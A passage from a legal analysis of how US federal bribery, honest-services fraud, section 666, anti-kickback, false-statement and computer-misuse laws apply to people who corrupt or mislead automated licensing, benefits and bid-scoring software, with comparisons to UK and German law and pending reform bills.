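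In *Percoco v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court considered whether a private person can owe the public a duty of honest services. Joseph Percoco had left his job as a senior aide to New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, to manage Cuomo's re-election campaign. While out of government, he accepted $35,000 to help a property developer avoid having to make an agreement with labour unions, and he urged a state official to drop the requirement. The trial judge told the jury that Percoco owed the public a duty if he dominated and controlled government business and people in government relied on him because of a special relationship. The Court found that standard too vague because it could describe an influential lobbyist. But it refused to hold that private people can never owe the duty. A person outside government may become its agent by agreement, and an agent owes loyalty to the government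 and through it to the public.

Informal influence over an agency is therefore not enough to create the duty, but a contract under which the vendor acts for the agency and takes its instructions might be. A contractor's employee who releases licence decisions in the agency's name probably owes the duty, while an engineer who sells a standard product does not. The engineer who sets the rules may or may not owe it, depending on whether the agency is buying advice or delegating part of its work.

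In February 2026 the Eleventh Circuit (2026) issued an unpublished decision in *United States v. Shirley*. Michael Shirley's company, Praetorian, had a $12,500-a-month consulting contract with Joel Greenberg, the tax collector of Seminole County, Florida, but did little legitimate work for the money. Shirley paid Greenberg $6,000, and the contract continued even as the office cut others to save money. The trial judge told the jury that a person working for an agency under contract, not only a member of its staff, could be a public official.

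Shirley argued that this instruction was too broad after *Percoco*. The court upheld it, mainly because it could not have affected the verdict. A public official commits honest-services fraud by seeking or accepting a bribe, and prosecutors had accused Greenberg of doing that, while Shirley paid. The ruling therefore gives only modest support to a case against a vendor engineer, who would be taking the money.

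The Eleventh Circuit said more about contractors when it reviewed Shirley's sentence. The federal sentencing guidelines set a higher starting point for public officials, and Shirley objected that he was an independent contractor. The court replied that what mattered was his responsibilities rather than his employment status. Praetorian's role included planning and "technological review and guidance", and it had bought over $220,000 of supplies and services, so Shirley in effect decided how the office spent that money. A vendor that decides who receives a benefit seems easier to treat as a public official. However, judges must read "public official" broadly under the guidelines, and courts do not read offences that way after *Percoco*.

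Even if the engineer owes the public a duty, prosecutors may still have trouble proving an official act. Sauer, Duva and Lieberman explain in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that the Second Circuit requires prosecutors to prove that the person agreed to an official act and knew which specific question or matter it concerned. The brief defends the conviction of Edward Mangano, the chief executive of Nassau County, New York, who had pressed officials of a town in the county to guarantee loans for a restaurant owner. The owner was paying Mangano's wife about $100,000 a year for a job with no duties.

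Prosecutors can avoid this requirement by relying on the engineer's duty to the vendor. *Skilling* treated an employee's duty to an employer as a fiduciary duty, and a private company does not perform official acts. An engineer who secretly takes $5,000 to corrupt the company's product breaches that duty. The scheme must also use the mail or interstate communications, which remote changes to software usually do. This may be the best charge against an engineer who works on a standard package. It fails if the vendor's owners approved the deal and the company kept the money, because the engineer was then doing what the employer wanted.

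### State systems and federal-program bribery

Many automated systems belong to state governments, even when federal money pays for the benefits. Section 201 covers some of the people who work on these systems. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1991) describes an administrator at an Alaskan state housing authority who took $20,000 connected with a warehouse lease and repair work. He was a public official because he ran a renovation programme in which the federal housing department had to approve all spending. The brief contrasts him with a New York City employee whose convictions for a similar offence were overturned in the 1970s. A later court explained that the city, not the federal government, had controlled the money in the New York case.

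Federal-program bribery, under section 666, does not require this inquiry into federal control. It punishes an "agent" of a state or local government, or of another organisation, who corruptly accepts something of value in connection with that body's business, and it punishes the payer too. The government or organisation must receive more than $10,000 in a year under a federal programme. Every state receives far more than that, and prosecutors don't have to trace the bribe to federal funds. A state licensing board may therefore be covered even if the federal government has no interest in its licences.

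The second threshold is that the business the bribe was meant to influence must involve "any thing of value of $5,000 or more", as quoted in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Madigan*. The bribe itself can be smaller. In *United States v. Hardin* (2017), as summarised by Justia, a defendant took several payments, one of them $1,100, over a contract for shuttle buses. He argued that his acquittal on one count left the rest below the threshold, but the trial judge let the other convictions stand.

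A single month of food assistance would be worth less than $5,000, but a "series of transactions" also counts, so a year's payments might be enough. Licences are harder to value because they usually have no market price. If an applicant pays a vendor engineer $800 for a state hairdressing licence, prosecutors will need evidence of what the licence was worth, such as the income it allowed the applicant to earn.

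The harder question for vendors is who counts as an agent. The statute defines an agent as "a person authorized to act on behalf of another person or a government", and its examples include employees, managers and representatives. A vendor's engineer could be an agent of the vendor, the state, or both.

Section 666 usually does not cover bribing someone who is only the vendor's agent, because the vendor itself would have to receive the federal benefits. In *United States v. Copeland* (1998), which involved companies with defence contracts, the Eleventh Circuit vacated the section 666 convictions because, according to Punch and Jurists' summary, a defence contract alone does not bring a commercial company under the law. The same reasoning applies to a software company that sells its services at a commercial price.

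Bribery charges can reach people who run a private organisation that administers a federal programme. Aimee Bock founded Feeding Our Future, a Minnesota nonprofit that sponsored sites in the federal child nutrition programme. Prosecutors accused her of taking bribes from people who ran fraudulent sites. According to *Snyder and the Evolving Jurisprudence Surrounding Public Corruption Statutes*, an article in the defence lawyers' magazine The Champion, the alleged payments ranged from $1,500 to $310,000, and the trial judge found that the indictment adequately alleged bribery.

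Prosecutors would therefore usually try to show that a commercial vendor's engineer was an agent of the state. In *United States v. Vitillo* (2007), the Third Circuit held that an independent contractor can be an agent under section 666 if the contractor acts as a manager or representative of the public body. An engineer who runs a state's benefits system and has authority to correct its decisions plausibly qualifies, but one who only delivers the software does not.

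The engineer must also be an agent of the body whose business the bribe concerns. The Second Circuit overturned Mangano's section 666 convictions because the loan guarantees were the town's business and he was an agent of the county. Many states share systems or buy them through a central technology department. An engineer authorised to act only for that department could argue that the licences were another agency's business, though the argument is weaker if prosecutors can name the whole state government as the relevant body.

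### Whether section 666 requires an official act

Section 666 refers to "any business, transaction, or series of transactions" and does not use the term "official act". Most courts that have decided the point have held that the section does not require an official act. In *United States v. Boyland* (2017), the Second Circuit reviewed the convictions of William Boyland, a New York state legislator who had offered to arrange permits, grants and demolition contracts for undercover FBI agents. The court found that the jury instructions on honest-services fraud were wrong under *McDonnell*, but that the error had not affected the verdict. It found no such error in the instructions on section 666, which it called "more expansive" than section 201.

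The same court repeated this view in the case of Ng Lap Seng, a Macau property developer who had bribed two UN diplomats to win support for a conference centre there. The New York Law Journal (2019) reports that the court found neither section 666 nor the federal law against foreign bribery limited to official acts. The Eleventh Circuit had already taken this position on section 666 in 2010. In *United States v. Roberson* (Justia, 2021), it applied the rule again after *McDonnell*, to payments made through an Alabama legislator's charitable foundation.

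When software grants a state benefit, the grant is plainly part of the state's business, whoever or whatever decided it. Prosecutors therefore do not need to find an official who made the decision, or to argue that changing a setting resembles a lawsuit or a hearing. A bribe that might not count as official-act bribery at a federal agency could be easier to prosecute at a state agency.

Prosecutors can give up this advantage by accident. In *United States v. Skelos*, they had asked the trial judge to define the section 666 charges in terms of official acts, so the Second Circuit held them to *McDonnell*. The government also agreed to an official-act requirement for the section 666 charges when it tried Michael Madigan, the former speaker of the Illinois House, whose allies had received more than $1.3 million from an electricity company for little or no work. The Seventh Circuit therefore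 applied *McDonnell* in April 2026, and upheld the convictions because the jury instructions had met its standard.

Lawyers disagree about how far the Seventh Circuit has extended the official-act analysis to section 666. Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal* describes another of the court's 2026 decisions, *United States v. Cui*, as incorporating that analysis into the statute. According to a commentary on Casemine, a legal research site, the decision borrows ideas from *McDonnell* without making an official act an element of the offence. The second reading seems safer, since the Seventh Circuit noted that the Supreme Court had not settled the point in *Snyder*. The Supreme Court declined to hear Madigan's appeal in December 2026, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to review case of disgraced Illinois political leader* (2026), so the question remains open.

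### Payments after the decision

*Snyder* narrowed section 666 in a different way, by excluding gratuities. The Supreme Court relied partly on the statute's history. Congress first borrowed language from the federal gratuity offence, but two years later rewrote section 666 on the model of the bribery offence. The penalties also supported this reading. If section 666 covered gratuities, a state employee could receive ten years in prison for accepting a thank-you payment that would bring a federal employee at most two. About 19 million state and local officials would also have had to guess which gifts were criminal.

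An engineer who accepts $2,000 from a grateful applicant does not violate section 666 unless the two agreed on the payment before the engineer acted. Prosecutors may have to infer such an agreement from what the two did.

*United States v. Macrina* (2024), one of the first appeals after *Snyder*, shows how they can do so when someone has altered an evaluation. Jo Ann Macrina ran Atlanta's water department, which was choosing a firm for a large architecture and engineering contract. The evaluators did not select Jeff Jafari's company. According to The Champion, Macrina then started a new evaluation, replaced two members of the committee, and gave Jafari's company a higher score than any other evaluator did. The company won the contract.

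According to the Department of Justice, Macrina accepted jewellery, landscaping at her home, a room in a luxury hotel in Dubai and $10,000 in cash while in office. Soon after she left, she went to work for Jafari and received another $30,000 in four payments. She called the benefits gratuities, but the Eleventh Circuit held that the jury could find a corrupt agreement made before her decisions. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2024) reported that she was serving four and a half years in prison.

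If software had scored the bids, a vendor engineer could have achieved the same result by giving more weight to a quality that only Jafari's company had. The contract would easily have met the $5,000 threshold, but the agreement might have been harder to prove. The replaced colleagues and unusually high mark in Macrina's rescoring served as evidence, while a changed weight might look like routine maintenance unless the vendor kept a record of who had asked for it and why. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the engineer was the city's agent, which was obvious in Macrina's case.

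### The Anti-Kickback Act for government contracts

The Anti-Kickback Act of 1986 forbids giving anything of value to a contractor, a subcontractor or one of their employees to "improperly obtain or reward favorable treatment" in connection with a federal contract. Accepting such a payment is also an offence. The maximum sentence is ten years. In *Copeland*, the Eleventh Circuit vacated convictions under section 666 but rejected a challenge to those under the Act, which shows that the Act can cover bribery at commercial companies that section 666 does not reach.

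The Act does not require a public official or an official act. Because it covers rewards, it can also apply to a thank-you payment that no one promised in advance. It may even cover an engineer who works on a standard package, as long as the vendor supplies the package under a federal contract or subcontract.

The Act is harder to apply to a licence applicant who bribes the vendor, because the favourable treatment must be "in connection with" the government contract. In a typical case, a supplier pays a contractor's purchasing manager to choose its parts, and the government ends up paying more. A licence applicant is not trying to sell the vendor anything. Prosecutors could argue that the contract requires the vendor to score applications, so a better score is favourable treatment in connection with it. The Act's wording supports that argument, but the defence would answer that Congress was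 concerned with corruption in purchasing and subcontracting. No court appears to have applied the Act to someone who wanted a licence. The Act applies more clearly if a subcontractor pays the vendor's engineer to accept defective scoring code. It does not cover contracts with state governments.

### Practice Fusion and the opioid alerts

The closest precedent for paying a software vendor to change its output comes from medicine. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, supplied doctors with software that kept patients' records and displayed clinical alerts suggesting care or treatment while the doctor was dealing with a patient. In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations into payments it had taken from drug companies to shape those alerts.

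According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion asked a major opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. The drug company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Both companies believed the alert would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and Practice Fusion advertised the expected return on the investment. Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) notes that the settlement identified the drug company only as "Pharma Co. X".

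The government also alleged thirteen other arrangements of this kind. Drug companies helped choose the medical guidelines behind an alert, set the conditions that triggered it, and sometimes drafted its wording. The alerts did not always match accepted medical standards. Doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after seeing such alerts between 2014 and 2019, though that does not show how many they would have written anyway.

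Practice Fusion admitted the opioid scheme and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but do not pursue them while the company meets certain conditions. It paid a criminal fine of about $25.4 million and gave up the nearly $1 million it had received. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims, some of them over false statements the company made to get its software certified. An independent body had to approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could use it, and the company had to publish documents about its conduct. The Department of Justice called the prosecution the first criminal case against a vendor of health records software.

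Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with violating the health-care Anti-Kickback Statute and conspiring to do so. The statute, which is separate from the Anti-Kickback Act for government contracts, forbids taking payment in return for recommending or arranging the purchase of goods that a federal health programme may pay for. The offence was complete once the company knowingly sold its influence over prescriptions that such programmes would fund.

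Section 201 would not have applied to the Practice Fusion case. The company sold its software to private medical practices and was not carrying out a federal programme, so neither it nor its engineers were public officials under *Dixson*. The doctors who chose what to prescribe were not public officials either. Medicare might pay for a prescription, but the choice of drug was a medical decision, and no question about it was pending before the government.

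The case shows that prosecutors can treat a change to software as what a corrupt payment bought, even when a human professional makes the final decision. The prosecutors relied heavily, however, on a law specific to health care. That law might apply to a supplier who pays one of Medicare's private reviewers to approve a treatment, if a court regards the approval as arranging for the treatment's purchase. It would not apply to a company that sold favourable weights to licence applicants.

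## Manipulating the system without paying anyone

In the fifth route to a licence, the applicant pays nobody and writes the application so that the software scores it too high. Section 201 does not apply without a payment or an offer of one. The conduct is a federal crime only if the laws on fraud, false statements or computer misuse cover it.

An applicant can mislead the software by stating something false, such as experience they do not have. They can also state only true facts in wording that the software overrates, or add text that raises the score but would mean nothing to a human examiner. Liability depends heavily on which of these the applicant did. It also depends on what the agency hands over, because federal fraud law protects money and property, and a licence may be neither.

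### Benefits and contracts

Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property through falsehoods, carried out with interstate communications such as the internet. It is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Mail fraud is the equivalent crime by post, and courts interpret the two statutes alike. False benefit claims easily fit the definition. For example, someone who sends the Department of Veterans Affairs a forged death certificate obtains the government's money if the department's software then starts a monthly payment.

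Contract fraud used to be harder to prosecute, because a winning bidder usually gives the agency something in return. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the defendants were Alpha, a painting company, and its project manager, Stamatios Kousisis, who had bid for work on a Philadelphia bridge and railway station. Pennsylvania's transport department required bidders to pass a share of each contract to a disadvantaged business, and Kousisis promised to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from one called Markias. Markias supplied no paint. It earned about $170,000 by adding a few percent to the real suppliers' invoices and passing them on. Alpha painted to the department's satisfaction and made a gross profit of more than $20 million.

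The defendants argued that Pennsylvania had received what it paid for. Justice Amy Coney Barrett replied that the statute requires a scheme to obtain money and does not mention loss. An art collector "obtains" a sculpture even if she pays full price for it. Barrett also cited an 1840 case from Maine, in which a man traded away a horse by pretending it was another horse, called "the Charley". The court upheld his conviction even though he claimed the animal was just as good. A company that lies to bid-scoring software about its subcontractors would be in much the same position as Alpha, however well it did the work.

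In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court limited how prosecutors can describe such a scheme. Louis Ciminelli's construction company paid a lobbyist between $100,000 and $180,000 a year to help it win state-funded work in New York. The lobbyist, Ciminelli and a board member of the nonprofit that awarded the contracts tailored the selection criteria to the company's features. The company won a $750 million project in Buffalo.

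Prosecutors argued that the scheme had deprived the nonprofit of its "right to control" its assets by denying it information it needed to spend its money wisely. The Court unanimously held that such information is not property. An earlier indictment had treated the contracts themselves as the property, but prosecutors had abandoned that theory. The Court would not uphold the convictions on a theory the jury had never considered.

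Someone who rigs a software evaluation of bids can therefore be guilty of wire fraud, but prosecutors should charge a scheme to get the contract money by deception, not a scheme to withhold information from the agency. If a bidder deceived nobody and only benefited from scoring criteria that suited it, prosecutors may have no fraud to charge.

### Why a licence is different

In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a false application for a licence to run video poker machines at a truck stop in Slidell, Louisiana. Carl Cleveland, a New Orleans lawyer, had helped Fred Goodson prepare the application, which named Goodson's adult children as the business's only owners. According to prosecutors, Cleveland and Goodson were the true owners and hid this because they had tax and financial problems that could have cost them the licence. The state issued the licence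 in 1992 and renewed it three times. The trial judge sentenced Cleveland to 121 months in prison for mail fraud and for money-laundering and racketeering offences that depended on the fraud.

The Court reversed the mail-fraud conviction. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the object of the fraud must be property in the victim's hands, and that a licence is not property in the hands of the regulator that issues it. The government had pointed to the money involved, including a $10,000 application fee and 32.5 percent of the net revenue from each machine. But Louisiana collected most of this only after it issued a licence, and Goodson's partnership had paid its full share, more than $1.2 million in three years.

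The government also compared Louisiana to a company that chooses its franchisees. Ginsburg answered that the state was not in the video poker business and that its right to choose licensees was simply its "sovereign power to regulate". She accepted that a licence might be valuable property for its holder, but what matters under the statute is what the victim loses.

*Kelly v. United States* (2020) extended this reasoning to regulatory decisions other than licensing. Bridget Anne Kelly, an aide to Governor Chris Christie of New Jersey, and William Baroni, a senior official of the Port Authority, closed traffic lanes on the George Washington Bridge under the pretence of a traffic study, according to Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Unanimously Overturns Bridgegate Scandal Convictions*. They wanted to punish the mayor of Fort Lee, whose residents used the lanes. Justice Elena Kagan compared the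 closure to deciding "which drivers had a 'license' to use which lanes" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Kelly v. United States*). The officials had lied and behaved badly, but they had not set out to take property.

Both cases concerned state or local matters, and one of Ginsburg's reasons was that federal prosecutors should not police state licensing without clear authority from Congress. That reason does not apply when a federal agency issues the licence. The argument about property still applies, and one of the lower-court decisions Ginsburg cited to support it concerned a federal arms export licence. In *Kousisis*, the Court again gave "tricking the Government into handing over a gaming license" as an example of conduct outside its fraud theory.

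An applicant who lies to turn a score of 62 into a 70 has therefore probably not committed wire fraud. The same lie to a human examiner would not be wire fraud either, so the result does not depend on the software. Prosecutors would also have difficulty arguing that the lie was wire fraud because it saved the applicant a small fee. Money has to be an aim of the scheme, and under *Kelly* an "incidental byproduct" is not enough.

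### False statements to a federal agency

Section 1001 of title 18 covers much of this conduct. It punishes anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of a branch of the federal government, normally with up to five years in prison. The statement need not be made under oath. As the Court noted in *Kousisis*, the section is not limited to schemes for money or property, so a lie on a federal licence application can fall under it.

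The lie must be "material". In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the Supreme Court described a material statement as one that has a "natural tendency to influence", or is capable of influencing, the decision of the body that receives it. That body is the agency, so a lie can be material even if no official read the application. A false answer worth eight points clearly meets this test. Software may make materiality easier to prove, because an investigator can resubmit the application with the truthful answer and compare the scores.

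Some details would seem trivial to a human examiner but count heavily in the software's scoring. *Kousisis* offers some help in deciding whether a false statement about such a detail is material, although it discusses materiality under the fraud statutes. Under the traditional test, a false statement is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or if the defendant knew or should have known that the recipient would probably regard it as important. An applicant who chose a false detail because the software rewards it would struggle to argue that it was unimportant. A court would have to accept that a program can regard something as important, but the Supreme Court also described materiality as concerning the recipient's "likely or actual behavior", and software behaves differently when its inputs change.

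Section 1001 is harder to use against an applicant who tells no outright lie. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a similar law about false statements to lenders does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Section 1001 is wider because it also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". Courts have generally required a duty to disclose the fact, and a direct question on an official form can create that duty. An applicant who leaves out a past conviction that the form asks about may therefore be guilty. Describing a real qualification in words that the software overrates is probably not a crime, just as it would not be a crime to learn which phrases a particular examiner liked.

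Text that only the software responds to is the hardest case, because it may make no claim about the applicant. Prosecutors could call it a trick to conceal that the applicant does not qualify, but that would stretch the section. They would have a better argument under section 371, the federal conspiracy statute, but only if at least two people had planned it together. Section 371 covers agreements to defraud the United States, which under *Hammerschmidt* include agreements to obstruct an agency's work by deceit. *Kousisis* confirms that this offence, too, is not limited to money or property.

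Whether the fifth route is a crime therefore depends mostly on what the applicant wrote. A false statement in an application for a federal licence is probably a crime under section 1001, while an application containing only true statements, however carefully chosen, is probably not a federal crime. For a state licence, section 1001 applies only if the false statement concerns some federal matter. State law may punish the lie instead, as in *Cleveland*, where Louisiana had a separate offence for false statements in video poker applications.

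### Computer access after Van Buren

The other obvious candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whose main provision applies to anyone who "accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Narrows Scope Of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, 2021). Prosecutors used it against Nathan Van Buren, the Georgia police sergeant who sold a licence-plate search and whose honest-services conviction the Eleventh Circuit vacated.

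Van Buren was allowed to use the database only for police work. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that breaking this restriction did not exceed his authorised access. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases, and not by looking at permitted information for a bad reason. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) explains that the same "gates-up-or-down" test applies to outsiders and insiders. The test is whether the person has permission to enter the system, or the relevant part of it.

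An applicant who fills in a public form has permission to use it, so a misleading answer does not make the access unauthorised. If the applicant logs in with an operator's stolen password, the access is plainly unauthorised, and prosecutors need not show that a licence is property.

An operator who is authorized to open and correct every record probably does not violate this provision by looking one up for a friend. An employee who uses another person's account to reach restricted functions has a weaker defence. Vincent Slater, the tax supervisor who used his coworkers' accounts, bypassed this kind of restriction.

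Some restrictions are harder to classify. In *Paitsel*, the D.C. Circuit described how the CLEAR database restricted what users could see if they said they had no permitted purpose. One could call that screen a closed gate, which Paitsel opened with a false answer, or just a question about his motives. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether only technical barriers can close a gate or whether contracts and policies can too, and a screen that lets in anybody who selects the right answer has features of both. If Paitsel had done the searches as an unpaid favour, they would not have been bribery, and how to classify the screen would have mattered much more.

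The Act also makes it an offence to intentionally cause "damage" to a computer without authorisation, and damage includes impairing the integrity of data. This might cover an operator who secretly corrupts the scoring weights, even if the operator was entitled to log in. It would be hard to argue that an applicant damaged the system by submitting a misleading form that it processed in the usual way.

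Officials who manipulate results without taking payment are a wider problem for federal law. Renfro, in *The Need for a Clear Statement After "Bridgegate"* (2022), argues that the Supreme Court has made it nearly impossible to prosecute officials who abuse their power without a bribe, a theft or a scheme to obtain money or property. One of Renfro's examples is a state probation agency whose managers inflated candidates' ranking scores so that people favoured by legislators got jobs. The managers hoped for helpful legislation in return, but the case produced no lasting corruption convictions. Renfro mainly discusses state and local government. A federal operator who raised a friend's score without being paid might still face a charge under section 1001, which covers false entries by government employees as well as lies by the public.

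### The old rule that a machine cannot be deceived

Courts had to deal with people cheating machines long before agencies automated licences. In 1903 an English judge, Mr Justice Buckley, defined deceiving as inducing "a man to believe that a thing is true which is false". A machine has no beliefs, so on that definition nobody can deceive one. English courts could sometimes use the law of theft instead. In 1887 they upheld the larceny convictions of men who had put a brass disc into a cigarette machine in place of a penny, because the men had taken cigarettes without the owner's consent. Theft law did not help when the machine provided a service, because there was nothing to steal.

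The United Kingdom's Fraud Act 2006 replaced the deception offences with one that depends on what the defendant represented and intended, whether or not anyone believed the representation. A defendant could still have argued that a person cannot make a representation to a machine, so section 2(5) treats a representation as made if someone submits it "in any form" to a system or device "designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", with or without human intervention. The government's explanatory notes give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. The notes also describe it as artificial to treat software differently from older systems, such as the post, in which a false message might never reach a human reader.

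The British offence could cover some applicants whom section 1001 does not, because a representation counts as false if it is misleading and the person making it knows that it is or might be misleading. The defendant must intend a gain or loss in money or other property, but the gain can be their own. A person who lies to get a licence in order to earn money from it might therefore be guilty, depending on how directly the earnings must follow from the lie. In *Cleveland*, by contrast, the issue was what the regulator stood to lose.

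Ordinary fraud under section 263 of the German Criminal Code requires the offender to create or maintain a mistaken belief that leads somebody to part with property. This left out people who got money by feeding false data to a computer, so in 1986 the legislature added section 263a, on computer fraud. Instead of a mistaken belief, it requires the offender to influence the result of a data-processing operation by setting up the program incorrectly, using incorrect or incomplete data, using data without authority, or otherwise interfering with the processing without authority. The wording about the program could cover a corrupt engineer, and the wording about data could cover a lying applicant. But the offence also requires damage to somebody's property, so a wrongly issued licence would normally fall outside it, much as it falls outside American wire fraud.

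United States federal law has no general provision like either of these, but it probably has less need for one. The wire fraud statute punishes the scheme itself, and the Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that prosecutors need not prove that the victim relied on the lie. A defendant could still argue that Congress took the word "defraud" from the common law, which required deceiving a human mind. Under *Kousisis*, however, a common-law term keeps its old meaning only to the extent that the meaning was settled. The defendant would have difficulty showing that courts had settled how the word applied to machines by 1952, when Congress passed the statute. Prosecutors could respond similarly to an official charged with fraud bribery who argued that nobody can defraud a computer.

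### How far the comparison with bribery goes

Fraud law could adapt to machines because the victim is whoever loses the money, not the machine. A bank loses the same amount whether a cashier or a cash machine pays it out. Likewise, a bribed operator of an automated system can harm the public as much as a bribed examiner. If bribery law existed only to keep decisions accurate, there would be a strong case for ignoring whether a person or a machine made them.

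But bribery law also protects the loyalty of officials, so an official who sells a licence commits bribery even if the applicant deserved it. Software has no loyalty, so a legislature that treated an offer to a machine as an offer to an official would be punishing an attempt to corrupt something that cannot be corrupted. Parliament could treat a lie to a machine as a representation without this problem, because the wrong in that case is what the defendant said and intended.

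This difference matters much less when an operator or engineer takes the money, because a person has been disloyal regardless of what the software does afterwards. It matters most when an applicant types an offer of $5,000 into the chat interface and gets a passing score. The offer looks more like a misleading input than a bribe, but it does not fit section 1001 well either, since the applicant may have been willing to pay and the offer may therefore not have been false.

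## Proposals to change the law

Since *McDonnell*, members of Congress have introduced several bills to widen the definition of an official act. Their sponsors were mostly thinking of politicians who sell influence and did not discuss applying the bills to licensing software. Congress could deal with software more directly by attributing automated decisions to the responsible official, or by punishing payments to anyone who can alter an official system. No bill appears to propose either change.

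### Bills to widen "official act"

Representative Claudia Tenney's *Upholding the Integrity of Public Officials Act of 2021* would have replaced the present definition of "official act" with one that covers anything a public official does, or is going to do, "under color of official authority". The bill got no further than a House subcommittee, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket (2021). ProPublica's *Upholding the Integrity of Public Officials Act of 2017* (2017) summarises an earlier version, which also failed to become law.

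In March 2024, after prosecutors had charged Senator Bob Menendez with taking bribes that included gold bars, Representative Angie Craig introduced the GOLD Standard Act. Axios' *Menendez indictments inspire bipartisan bribery bill* (2024) reported that its sponsors came from both parties and meant it as a response to *McDonnell*. According to a summary from Craig's office, the bill would have added any approval, disapproval, recommendation, advice or investigation to the definition of "official act".

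The current proposal is Representative Emilia Sykes's *Closing Bribery Loopholes Act* (2025). It would add "any act within the range of official duty" and any "recommendation" on a pending matter to the definition of "official act", and would let an official act consist of a "course of conduct". Congress Docket (2025) shows no action on the bill since the House referred it to the Judiciary Committee on 4 June 2025. The Office of Rep. Sykes (2026) called for it again in June 2026, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced a Senate bill of the same name (2026) in July. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

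The phrase "within the range of official duty" comes from *Birdsall*. The Congressional Research Service's *Prosecution of Public Corruption* (2012) explains that the Senate passed a similar definition in February 2012 to overcome *Valdes*, but the House removed it before the bill became law. The words "course of conduct" were meant to free prosecutors from having to match each payment to a particular act. They would help in prosecuting a company that pays an operator $1,000 a month to "look after" its applications.

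In the licence example, Sykes's bill would make it easier to prosecute an operator who lowers the passing score for everyone. If managing the settings is part of the operator's job, prosecutors would not have to show that any question was pending. The bill would be less useful against an operator who has a password but no responsibility for scores, because the change might fall outside the range of that operator's duty. Tenney's wording fits that case better, since federal law generally uses "color" of authority to describe the misuse of an office's power. The GOLD Standard Act might cover an override as an "approval", but a lower passing score is harder to fit into its list. None of these bills would make software, or an engineer without federal responsibilities, a public official.

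A broader definition would also expand the gratuity offence, which covers only official acts. Giving a speech to farmers is within the range of the Secretary of Agriculture's duty, so under Sykes's bill the free lunch discussed in *Sun-Diamond* could be a gift for an official act, unless ethics rules excused it. The drafters of the 2012 proposals added an exception for gifts that rules permit, and the House version limited section 201 to cases involving at least $1,000. Sykes's bill has neither safeguard. However, a $1,000 minimum would have exempted an operator who sold an override for $500.

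It is uncertain whether the next Congress will take up the definition. KLCC's *Will Congress finally tackle government corruption?* (2026) reported in November that corruption was among voters' top concerns but that people had different ideas about what to do about it. *Restoring Faith in Government*, an agenda from the New Democrat Coalition of House Democrats, proposes a ban on insider trading by federal officials and other measures, but no change to the bribery statute.

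Other bills respond to *Snyder*. Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Propose Ban on Officials from Taking Tips for Services* (2025) describes a House bill on gratuities to state, local and tribal officials. *Merkley Renews Push to Crack Down on State and Local Corruption* (Park, 2026) reports that Senator Jeff Merkley reintroduced a bill on state and local gratuities in September 2026. These bills might cover a thank-you payment to someone who runs a state licensing system, but they would not affect the federal licence example.

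### Borrowing from foreign-bribery law

Mance and Mistree (2022) argue in *The Bribery Double Standard* that American law treats bribery of foreign officials more strictly than bribery of American officials. They would leave the definition of an official act unchanged and borrow from the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the 1977 law against bribing foreign officials.

The main example is William Jefferson, a Louisiana congressman who accepted a briefcase containing $100,000 in 2005. He was supposed to use part of the money, and his position, to get American and Nigerian officials to favour a technology company. In 2017 a federal judge threw out several of his convictions because of *McDonnell* but kept the charge concerning the planned bribery of Nigerians.

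Mance and Mistree would add a fourth bribery offence to section 201, covering payments "to secure any improper advantage". The foreign-bribery law has similar wording. It originally used much the same language as section 201, but in 1998 Congress added payments for "securing any improper advantage" to comply with an international convention. The Second Circuit held in Ng Lap Seng's case that the foreign-bribery law is not limited to official acts. Mance and Mistree would also have the Attorney General publish guidelines and give opinions on planned conduct.

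There is limited evidence that the new wording would increase enforcement. Mance and Mistree report that foreign-bribery investigations rose from three in 2000 to 58 in 2016, but they also mention other causes, such as easier communication with foreign police and stricter financial disclosure rules for companies. The Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen says the Trump administration has since narrowed enforcement of the foreign-bribery law, so the double standard may now be smaller in practice than the text of the law suggests.

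The comparison also makes domestic law look weaker than it is. Mance and Mistree write that bribing a domestic official requires an intent to influence an official act, but the statute they propose to amend also prohibits fraud bribery and official-duty bribery. Their argument is most persuasive for politicians such as Jefferson, who sell influence without clearly breaking a specific rule.

"Improper advantage" would nevertheless cover much of the licence example. An applicant who scored 62 and got a licence by paying for an override or a lower passing score has gained an improper advantage, whoever made the decision. Prosecutors would not need to identify a rule that the operator broke, which would help if the agency had never written one. But the recipient would still have to be a public official, so the section would not cover an offer made only to the software.

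Paid corrections are a less clear case. If an operator demands $500 to fix a scanning error, the applicant gets only the score the rules require, so the advantage may not be improper. The foreign-bribery law also exempts payments to speed up routine government action, which can include issuing licences. Mance and Mistree leave open whether Congress should copy that exemption. Copying it for federal agencies would be a poor idea, because it could protect staff who charge applicants for doing their jobs.

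The proposed wording needs correction. In the offence covering officials who take bribes, "in return for" would be followed by "to secure any improper advantage", which is ungrammatical and does not specify whose advantage. Section 1352, the newer offence for foreign officials who take bribes, avoids the problem by referring to "conferring" an improper advantage.

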